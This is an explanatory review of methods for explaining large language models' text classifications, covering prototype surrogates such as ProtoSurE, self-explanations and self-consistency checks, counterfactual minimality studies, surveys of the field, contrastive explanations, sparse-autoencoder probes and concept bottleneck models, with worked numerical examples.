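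Even perfect agreement with the methods it copies would not make PLEX more faithful than they are. Training on thousands of scores may average out some of LIME's random noise, but the network also learns LIME's consistent errors, such as a wrong sign caused by the bandwidth. PLEX also needs the classifier's internal embeddings, so it can't be used on a closed LLM that returns only text. The models that the paper calls LLMs are fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models with 110 to 355 million parameters.

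### ProtoSurE: an imitation with prototypes

ProtoSurE explains an LLM's labels with a surrogate that covers all texts for a task, not just the neighborhood of one. Wei and colleagues (the lead author is a different Wei from the co-author of MExGen) train a prototype network to imitate the LLM, then present the network's own computation as the explanation. It works as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks.
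2. Turn the words of each sentence into embeddings with a pretrained encoder. Combine them into one sentence embedding, giving more weight to words that mattered to the LLM according to a separate attribution method.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the sentence embedding and every prototype.
4. Multiply the similarities by learned weights to get a score for each label, and add the scores of all the sentences.

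The prototypes start as the centers of clusters of training sentences and can move during training. To show a prototype to a reader, the program displays the training sentence nearest to it. Unlike ProtoPNet's image patches, this sentence only approximates the prototype.

The paper's example is a hotel review that the surrogate labels positive:

| Sentence about | Closest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
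|---|---|---|---|---|
| spotless room, comfortable bed | cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| helpful staff | service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| breakfast | breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| **score** | | | | **2.02** |

The score for "negative" is 0.45, so the classifier chooses "positive". This example leaves out the other prototypes, which also contribute to the real score because each sentence has some similarity to all of them. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and found that using more generally improved faithfulness. With a thousand prototypes, the three that a reader sees may account for only part of the score.

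Training minimizes

cross-entropy(LLM's label, surrogate's prediction) + 0.1 × L_proto + 0.1 × L_diversity

The first term is a distillation loss, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's output. L_proto is the negative of each prototype's highest similarity to any training sentence, averaged over all prototypes, so minimizing it keeps prototypes near real sentences. L_diversity is the average overlap between pairs of prototypes, and minimizing it discourages duplicates. The loss uses neither the correct labels nor the LLM's probabilities, which suits closed models but gives the surrogate no information about which decisions were close.

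It also needs few labels. For Llama 3.1 on hotel reviews, 128 texts were enough for 96.5% agreement with the LLM, and 1,024 raised this to 98.4%. Each text takes one call, not counting the attribution scores for step 2, so about a thousand calls would replace the 500,000.

### How faithful is the imitation?

Wei and colleagues explained four open LLMs (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on IMDb film reviews, hotel reviews, DBpedia encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. They report that the surrogate agreed with the LLM on 89.6% of texts on average. The table below gives averages over the four datasets for every model except Mistral. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are ERASER's two scores, computed here for whole sentences. The last two columns show the share of the text that had to be removed before the label changed, and how often removing only the top sentence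 changed it.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Share removed before label changed (lower is better) | Top sentence changed label (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.128 | 0.162 | 74.1% | 11.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.151 | 72.2% | 13.2% |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.151 | 74.1% | 12.5% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.114 | 0.166 | 75.8% | 11.3% |
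| ProtoSurE | 0.175 | 0.130 | 70.0% | 16.5% |

(The paper prints an average comprehensiveness of 0.192 for ProtoSurE, but its twelve individual results average 0.175. The averages for the other methods are correct.)

ProtoSurE has the best average in every column, though by modest margins. With Qwen2.5, occlusion did better on all four datasets on one measure, which tests whether removing sentences in order of importance lowers the LLM's confidence accordingly. For GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews, ProtoSurE again had the best scores, but its comprehensiveness was 0.005. This means that removing the sentences it ranked most important lowered the model's probability by half a percentage point, so the result is very weak evidence for the method.

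The surrogate gives a different label from the LLM on about one text in ten, and on three in ten for Llama 3.2 on DBpedia. A user can detect these cases by comparing the two labels, and should then discard the explanation. Even when the labels match, the surrogate may rely on different parts of the text. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right on 95% of film reviews, with independent errors, would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. The deletion tests therefore matter more than the 89.6% agreement rate.

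Step 2 is a further weakness, because it feeds another post hoc method's output into the surrogate. The experiments used relevancy maps, which combine attention with gradients and so require access to the LLM's weights. For a closed model, one would have to use something like SHAP, which needs many calls to the model, or leave this input out. Leaving it out seems to reduce agreement only slightly, since the maps raised it by just 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. The comparison with other methods didn't include the relevancy maps, so it doesn't show whether ProtoSurE is more faithful than the explanation it starts from.

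The comparison also put the rival methods at a disadvantage, because they score words and the researchers had to aggregate those scores into sentence scores. If the scores are simply added up, long sentences can gain importance from many small scores, and a strong positive word can cancel a strong negative one. An obvious method to compare against is removing each sentence in turn and recording the change in the LLM's probability, as MExGen's simplest version does. A 16-sentence review would need only 17 calls. With two labels, if there is a sentence whose removal changes the label, removing the sentence that lowers the original label's probability most will change it, so no method can do better on the last column of the table. Occlusion as tested here removed words, so the table doesn't show how much of ProtoSurE's lead would remain against sentence removal.

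## Asking the model to explain its own classification, 2023–2026

The cheapest way to explain an LLM's label is to ask the LLM why it chose it, which takes one more call at most. Researchers call the answer a self-explanation, and they have tested three kinds on classification. For the toy review "brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow", an LLM might

- list the important words, "dull" and "slow"
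- write a counterfactual, such as "brilliant acting, and the plot is gripping and fast"
- redact the decisive evidence and return "brilliant acting, but the plot is [REDACTED] and [REDACTED]".

All three explanations are plausible, but they may not be faithful, because an LLM can infer from the many film reviews in its training data which words ought to matter.

### Word scores from ChatGPT

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews and give every word a score between −1 and 1. They asked for the scores before the label in one prompt and after it in another. Because ChatGPT returned only text, they also asked it for a confidence between 0 and 1 to use in place of a probability. They compared its word scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which removes one word at a time, on ERASER's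 two measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better).

| Source of word scores | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Sufficiency, scores first | Comprehensiveness, label first | Sufficiency, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

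ChatGPT's own word-importance scores did about as well as LIME's, which took an average of 183 calls to the model and about 20 minutes per sentence. But the methods often disagreed about which words mattered.

Huang and colleagues suspected that their tests could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, because ChatGPT's stated confidence hardly changed when words were removed. It was 0.90 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" was left. With the prompt that asked for scores first, removing a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words.

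The word scores were also round. With the same prompt, ChatGPT used fewer than three different scores for an average sentence of 18 words. When the researchers added worked examples with finer scores, ChatGPT copied some of them. For instance, it gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a new sentence, the same score the word had in one of the examples. It seems to have imitated what such a list looks like instead of working out how much each word had contributed.

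### The self-consistency check

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided stated confidences altogether. Their self-consistency check has the LLM classify the text that results from its own explanation:

1. Ask the LLM for the label of the original text, and drop the text if the label is wrong.
2. Ask for one of the three kinds of explanation. If it is a list of words, a program replaces those words in the text with a redaction marker.
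3. Open a new session and ask for the label of the altered text, using the same prompt as in step 1. The permitted answers include "unknown".

A counterfactual passes if the LLM gives it the label the researchers asked for. A word list or a redaction passes if the LLM can no longer classify the text. The LLM classifies the text in a new session because the earlier request, if left in its context, would reveal the expected label.

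They applied the check to five open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on film reviews and three tasks about short passages. No kind of explanation was reliable for every model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon. The largest Llama 2 produced good word lists for natural language inference and for simple questions about where people were, but not for film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to its results. The researchers left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, partly because OpenAI kept updating them and partly because the license terms might have made the researchers liable for unfavorable findings.

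The redaction check can fail a word list that is correct. For example, an LLM that behaves like the toy classifier might name "dull" and "slow", exactly the words that made the review negative. Redacting those words leaves "brilliant acting, but the plot is", and the list fails if the LLM then answers "positive" because of "brilliant", as it may well do.

The check is easy to pass with counterfactuals. One reviewer called a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly "awful". Llama 2, instructed to make as few edits as possible, wrote an almost entirely new review that called the film a "must-see". The new review passed because the label changed, but this shows only that Llama 2 can tell praise from criticism. Madsen and colleagues also point out that an LLM can pass without any knowledge of itself. If it labels and edits reviews the way people do, its edits will usually get the intended label.

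### What happens without a new session

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar measured how much the new session matters in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025). They had seven open models write counterfactuals for six datasets, then asked each model to label its counterfactuals both in a new session and with the earlier conversation still in context.

One task was to predict people's incomes from descriptions based on census data. In a new session, 67% of the counterfactuals by Llama 3.3 (70B) received the intended label, compared with 99% when the earlier conversation was included. On hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan, including the conversation lowered the figure from 90% to 77%. The counterfactuals were the same in both conditions, so the labels depended on messages that should have been irrelevant.

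Most counterfactuals in the study were valid, but for school mathematics most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. In one example, Llama 3.1 (70B) had to change a problem with the answer 16 so that its own answer would become 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when it was given that problem again.

### The smallest change that would have worked

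An edit can pass the self-consistency check and still be much larger than necessary. With ordinary text, nobody can say how much larger, because there are too many possible edits to try. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using tables small enough to enumerate and putting each row into words. In the income task, the model is given a person's age and education and must predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 possible people. The other tasks were to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 possible houses) and whether a patient has heart disease (1,936 possible patients).

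The researchers had each LLM label every possible input. They could then look up the closest input to which the LLM gave the other label, which is the smallest valid counterfactual. It doesn't matter whether the labels are correct, because the test compares the LLM only with itself. They measured closeness by Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results:

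d(x, x′) = (1/p) × the sum, over the p features, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Suppose an LLM predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors is worth less than $1.5 million, but would predict more than that at 4,000 square feet. Area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet and is one of four features, so the smallest valid change has a distance of (1,000 / 9,500) / 4 = 0.026. If the LLM proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.643. This counterfactual is valid but overshoots by 0.617, which Mayne and colleagues call its excess distance. If the LLM proposes 3,500 square feet, the change is small but the label stays the same.

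They tested Gemma 2 (27B), Llama 3.3 (70B), two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one prompt, they asked only for a revised input that would change the LLM's answer. In another, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for valid counterfactuals.

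| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance | Exact minimum found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97.1% | 0.127 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest change | 36.3% | 0.019 | 18.1% |
| House prices | any change | 95.6% | 0.363 | 0.04% |
| House prices | smallest change | 19.6% | 0.026 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | any change | 97.9% | 0.357 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest change | 27.1% | 0.021 | 14.4% |

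When the models were free to make any change, their edits nearly always changed the label but were much larger than necessary. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time, which does not show where its threshold lies. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, most edits were too small to change the label. No model found the exact minimum for more than 32% of the inputs in any task.

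Counterfactuals that change too little to flip the prediction are more dangerous than those that change more than necessary, which are true but not very informative. A doctor might read that a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction from high risk to low risk, when it would have made no difference.

The trade-off between validity and minimality persisted when the researchers tried other distance measures, 20 rewordings of each prompt and more random sampling. Unstable labels didn't explain the failures either, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3's failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Some models were poor at calculating distances, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the closest of four houses only 71% of the time. But o3 always picked the closest house and still failed at the main task.

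The models seem unable to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote before it answered, and found that it compared distances correctly but treated the threshold as belonging to another model that it couldn't examine. Instructing it to imagine its own answer to at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that training does not normally reward a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate session. A simple program could find the exact minimum in these tasks by submitting possible edits in order of size, although it would need more calls.

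### Whether larger models do better

In a more recent study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Each model labeled a text, edited it as little as possible to change the label, and then labeled the result. The flip rate, which is the share of edits that changed the model's label, rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points each time model size doubled.

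The average hides where the improvement occurred. The table shows flip rates averaged over three prompts.

| Task and family | 1B or 1.5B | 7B or 8B | 32B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 4.2% | 90.0% | – | 89.3% |
| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 73.7% | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 19.8% | 63.4% | – | 88.5% |
| e-SNLI, Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 84.2% | 93.7% | 93.6% |

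Most of the gain came among the smallest models. On film reviews, Llama 3 did no better with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and Qwen 2.5 did not improve on either task between 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model in the study by Mayne and colleagues had 27 billion parameters, so their finding that more capable models had no clear advantage contradicts this less than it seems to. The Llama results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also fit this pattern. They report that smaller models usually succeeded more often, but on the hypothetical decisions Llama 3.1 succeeded 33% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 90% with 70 billion.

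The tasks also differed. An LLM can change the sentiment of a review without locating the point where the label changes, because replacing "dull" with "gripping" goes well past it. But it has to locate that point to find the smallest change in age that alters a predicted income.

The studies also measured minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edit with the original text, not with the smallest edit that would have worked. If an LLM replaces both "dull" and "slow" in the toy review, the edit looks small because seven of the nine words stay the same, but one replacement would have been enough to change the toy classifier's label. An LLM can therefore have a high flip rate with seemingly small edits and still overshoot in the way Mayne and colleagues found.

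The newest models tested in the studies described here were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, all released in the first four months of 2025. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

### Edits that look more human

Like FIZLE's two-step prompt, one of the three prompts used by Kalyvas and colleagues required the LLM to name the words behind its label and then change only those. To see whether the edits made sense to people, the researchers calculated the share of edits that fell inside the human rationales from ERASER. If an annotator had marked "dull and slow" in the toy review and an LLM changed "but", "dull" and "slow", the share would be two thirds.

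Naming the words first gave the highest share in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. It also produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 combinations. But in 13 of the 20, it flipped fewer labels than a prompt that kept the original classification in view while the LLM wrote its edit. Kalyvas and colleagues concluded that naming words first makes explanations look more human and minimal but less faithful. Their figures support this only in part, because naming words first flipped more labels than the plain request in 11 combinations. It flipped fewer than the plain request on both datasets for every Qwen model with at least 14 billion parameters. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the edits, so "more human" means only that the edits overlap more with the annotators' rationales.

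Tan, Cheung and colleagues at American Express wanted to explain classifications with fewer model calls than LIME or SHAP, which they estimate need 100 to 1,000 per text. In the main method of their 2025 paper, *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, an LLM labels a review, writes a counterfactual and labels that too. If the label has changed, the LLM compares the two versions and then names the most important words in the original. This takes four calls, whereas asking directly for the label and the words takes one.

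They scored the chosen words by masking them and asking the same LLM to fill the gaps so that the sentiment was reversed. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose label then flipped. On short film-review sentences, with two words chosen, the method raised this rate over asking directly from 77% to 82% for GPT-4o and from 82% to 90% for Llama 3 (70B). On Amazon reviews, the rate rose by at most two points. The method never did worse than asking directly, but each dataset had only 100 reviews, so a two-point difference is two reviews.

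A high rate is also weak evidence that the chosen words influenced the label, because the LLM could fill each gap with a short phrase. Replacing "is" with "is anything but" in "the plot is dull" reverses the meaning, even though "is" has no weight in the toy classifier. The researchers did not compare the chosen words with randomly chosen ones, which would have shown how often this happens.

### Predicting the model's next answer

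A self-explanation might help people even if it isn't faithful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with general-knowledge yes/no questions. A judge, either a person or an LLM, saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a variation of the question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and were either step-by-step reasoning written before the answer (chain of thought) or a justification written after it.

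Explanations raised a weaker LLM judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Justifications written afterwards helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. Hong and Roth report that GPT-4's explanations also helped people, who were told to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers varied the questions. When they added supporting facts to a question, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time even without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The weaker judge was right 40.5% of the time on the same questions, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because judges could decline to predict and lost accuracy when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from explanations making judges more willing to guess.

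These gains are weak evidence that the explanations were faithful. An explanation that gives a cheetah's top speed helps a judge predict the answer about the sports car, whether or not the model used that fact in its first answer. Explanations of sentiment labels can help less in this way, because the words that matter are already in the review. This may be one reason explanations of film-review labels did not clearly help the students in Hase and Bansal's study.

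## How research moved from classifiers to language models, 2020–2026

Hong and Roth could score their judges because every question had a yes-or-no answer. Most requests to a language model have no fixed set of answers, and since about 2022 much of the research on explanation has dealt with models that write free text.

### What the surveys covered

In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 papers from the previous seven years of the main conferences. Of these, 46 explained single predictions. The main technique was feature importance in 29 papers and a surrogate model, such as LIME's, in 8. The rest showed similar examples, displayed the steps of a derivation, or learned readable rules and programs. Counterfactuals were not among the survey's five techniques. In 32 papers, the researchers tested their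 explanations informally or not at all.

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues reviewed over 110 explanation methods in five families, one of which was counterfactual intervention. They also discussed the reasoning that language models write out, but noted that most methods still handled only a few kinds of task, such as classification. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, started with linear models and decision trees, then gave one section to explaining large language models and another to using them to explain other systems.

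These surveys had different scopes, so comparing them is weak evidence of a trend. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) counted papers instead. They collected 14,676 papers and used an LLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick out the 2,009 relevant ones and record the method in each. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found that over 90% of the LLM's entries were correct.

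The share of natural language processing (NLP) papers that used an LLM rose from 2.5% in 2022 to 27.6% in 2023 and 66.7% in 2024. (Each year runs from June to June.) Feature attribution fell from about 45% of NLP papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while explanations in ordinary language rose from about 10% to about 25%. The table compares the methods used in papers with and without LLMs in 2023 and 2024. "Outside" means fields such as medicine and the social sciences.

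| Method | NLP, no LLM | NLP, LLM | Outside, no LLM | Outside, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, except LIME and SHAP | 37.4% | 19.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| Counterfactuals | 3.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Self-explaining models | 7.1% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Explanations in ordinary language | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |
| Study of internal components | 10.6% | 15.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

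The number of papers roughly doubled after LLMs arrived, so researchers may well have published more papers on feature attribution than before, even though the older methods' share fell. The count ends in mid-2024 and classifies papers by model rather than task, so a paper about an LLM that labels film reviews counts as an LLM paper.

### From "why this label" to "why this word"

The toy classifier assigns one of two labels to "brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow". An LLM asked about the same review might answer "The review is mostly negative". It selects each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and each selection depends partly on the words before it. Someone who asks why the model gave this answer could be asking about the word "negative", the word "mostly" or the whole sentence. Mumuni and Mumuni observe that deleting a word and recording the change works for simple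 classification but is much harder to apply to generated text.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapted the older methods to explain a model's choice of a single next word. In its example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying".

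Yin and Neubig therefore asked why the model chose one word, the target, instead of another, the foil. Their version of word deletion gives the input word xᵢ the score

[q(target | x) − q(target | x without xᵢ)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without xᵢ)]

where q is the model's output for a possible next word. Suppose deleting "from" lowers the outputs for "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, while deleting "dog" lowers "barking" by 2 and raises "crying" by 0.5. Ordinary deletion gives "from" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 2. The contrastive scores are 0 and 2.5, so "dog" explains the choice. The result depends on the foil. With "walking" as the foil, Yin and Neubig found that "stop" mattered, probably because people usually stop things they dislike.

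A classifier with two labels already compares one label with the other. The toy score is the log-odds of "positive" against "negative", so the change in score after deleting "dull" measures how far the word shifted the score toward one label and away from the other. A language model has thousands of possible next tokens, so the researcher has to choose which alternative to compare against.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of them grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They used grammar rules to identify the word that should determine the choice, here "teenagers". For GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores picked out that word better than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. The advantage of contrastive scores was usually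 larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted word. But a model may not rely on the word that the grammar rules identify, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

Yin and Neubig also report that contrastive explanations helped people tell which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. Unlike in Hase and Bansal's forward test, people saw the explanation while they guessed, but Yin and Neubig thought word scores were unlikely to reveal the answer. The method explains only one word choice at a time, so covering a hundred-word reply would take a hundred explanations.

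### Reading the model's own reasoning

To explain a whole answer, most people read what the model writes about it. In a chain of thought about the toy review, the model might write that the reviewer praises the acting but complains twice about the plot, and conclude that the review is negative. According to Calderon and Reichart, chains of thought and explanations that users request directly have become the standard way to explain an LLM's output, although researchers consider them unfaithful.

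A chain of thought may be more trustworthy than a justification written after the answer, because the steps are already in the model's context when it produces the answer. Mumuni and Mumuni expect such text to be adequately faithful for this kind of reason, but they also cite experiments that point the other way. Turpin and others found that LLMs can write plausible reasoning in support of wrong answers. Bao and others found correct answers after faulty reasoning and wrong answers after sound reasoning, which suggests that the steps don't fully explain the answer.

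Lyu and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which the model writes its steps as a computer program and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The answer then has to follow from the steps, although nobody can see why the model wrote that program. This works well for arithmetic but would help less with the toy review, because a program that compares the numbers of complaints and compliments still needs the LLM to decide what counts as a complaint.

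### Classifiers built on internal features

Other researchers study what happens inside the model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly all entries are zero. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept, such as boredom.

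Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so it is hard to check directly whether the features capture them. Classification provides an indirect test. If the features capture useful concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should do well, especially when training examples are scarce or unreliable. Researchers usually compare this classifier with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the original activations.

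Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran this test on 113 datasets with two labels each. Their method has four steps:

1. Run each text through the language model, mainly Gemma 2 (9B), and record the activations at the last token.
2. Convert the activations into SAE features.
3. Select the features whose average values differ most between the two labels, usually 16 or 128 of them.
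4. Train a logistic regression on the selected features.

They compared the SAE classifiers with five ordinary methods trained on the activations themselves. Anyone who tries many SAEs on many datasets will find some wins by luck, so the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then tested whether adding SAEs to the options improved results on new texts. This procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful advantage with few training examples, unbalanced labels or wrong labels. When the new texts differed from the training texts, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the activations.

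In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature did this on English sentences with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On French translations its ROC-AUC was 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Another feature detected Italian subjects with a ROC-AUC of 0.989, but an LLM had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

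The SAE features did help to find faults in datasets. One feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period. This was an accident of the dataset, like "Posting" in the newsgroup messages, but logistic regression on the activations revealed it too. SAEs did have an advantage on one dataset, which was about grammar. A majority vote of three LLMs disagreed with a quarter of its labels, and on those sentences a single SAE feature agreed with the LLMs considerably more often than logistic regression did.

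Earlier results had been more encouraging. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call their findings "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. In 2024, Bricken and others had reported a slight advantage for SAEs on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE classifiers beat the ordinary methods on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. A 2025 study by Gallifant and others that favored SAEs had compared them only with probes on the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that this cannot explain every difference, since the studies also chose different features and classifiers.

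Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a reader's summary of the team's post, the test used new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and the linear probes were nearly perfect. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this test and the study of 113 datasets, so the two results are not fully independent.

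Goodfire, which was presenting its own SAE work, takes the opposing view in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*. It argues that tests may undervalue SAEs when the labels are clean and the data change little between training and use. That may be true of many benchmarks, but Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels, and both they and the DeepMind team tested on unfamiliar texts.

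Readability is another possible reason to use an SAE. A linear probe gives a weight to each of several thousand numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so a classifier with readable features could be worth having even if it is slightly less accurate. The French and Italian examples suggest that the feature descriptions are not yet reliable enough for this. Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain some information, and Lyu and colleagues point out that a model can hold information it doesn't use. Researchers still use classification as a test, and the experiments in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) include film reviews, news, product reviews and emotions.

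### Concepts with names

The designers of a concept bottleneck model name its concepts in advance, so no one has to guess what a feature means. One part of the model scores the concepts, and a second, simple part computes the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary models on two image tasks. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) applied the idea to fine-tuned text classifiers, with concepts such as "Food", which can be positive, negative or unknown in a restaurant review.

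Suppose a model scores the toy review 0.9 for "good acting" and 0.8 for "boring plot". With weights of +1.2 and −2.0 and a bias of +0.1, the total is 1.08 − 1.60 + 0.1 = −0.42, which gives a 0.40 probability that the review is positive. If a user sets the "boring plot" score to zero, the probability rises to 0.76. This is a counterfactual made by changing a concept score, without rewriting the review.

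*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that gets its concept scores without human annotators:

1. Start with a list of concepts, each associated with one label.
2. Use a sentence-embedding model to score how well each training text matches each concept.
3. Correct the scores. Negative scores become zero, and so do scores for concepts that belong to a different label from the text's own.
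4. Train a bottleneck layer on top of a language model to predict the corrected scores.
5. Train a linear layer to predict the label from the concept scores.

The resulting classifiers matched the accuracy of fine-tuned black-box models. The correction in step 3 contributed 3.5% on average, but it trains the layer to detect only the concepts that fit the label. The toy review is negative, so its training score for "good acting", a concept that belongs to positive reviews, would be zero even though the review calls the acting brilliant. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from concept scores that already contain the label, and the explanation of a mixed review could leave out the part that contradicts the predicted label.

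A concept bottleneck, like a prototype network, is transparent only in its last step. Calderon and Reichart still want more work on concept-based explanations, because concepts are easier to understand than scores for every word of a long text. Only about 2% of the papers they counted explained models in terms of concepts.

### Who still needs the older methods

One view is that perturbation and counterfactual methods are too local for general-purpose models. Lyu and colleagues write that such explanations are often specific to one example and don't show whether a fault is isolated or widespread. A developer who wants to know how an LLM behaves across thousands of tasks learns little from seeing which words affected the classification of one review. The methods also take a lot of compute to run on large models.

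The other view starts from the people a decision affects, such as patients or loan applicants, who want an explanation of that one decision. Calderon and Reichart found that 66.5% of the interpretability papers in healthcare used local explanations, compared with 57.3% in NLP. They also expect regulators to prefer methods that need only inputs and outputs, because the same test then works on any company's model. Customers of a closed LLM must use such methods, since probes and SAEs need activations that the provider does not reveal. Popularity is a poor argument for these methods, though. Calderon and Reichart think many researchers outside NLP choose LIME and SHAP because the software is familiar and easy to use, not because the methods suit their needs.

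Legal document review shows why the older methods remain practical. Mahoney and colleagues needed to explain a single fixed label, "responsive", and a document deserves that label if even one passage is responsive. A passage of 50 to 200 words is therefore a natural explanation. Besides scoring each passage separately, they remove it and calculate

(score of the document − score without the passage) / score of the document

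A passage's value is the fraction of the document's score that is lost when the passage is removed, or zero if removal raises the score. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the value is 0.75, and an attorney can read the passage and judge whether the label was right. The review platform had handled more than 130 legal matters by 2019, according to researchers who mostly work for the firm behind it. That figure covers the whole platform, not just the explanations. Like other methods that make one deletion at a time, the calculation can miss a responsive passage when the document contains a second one, so attorneys also need the separate scores.
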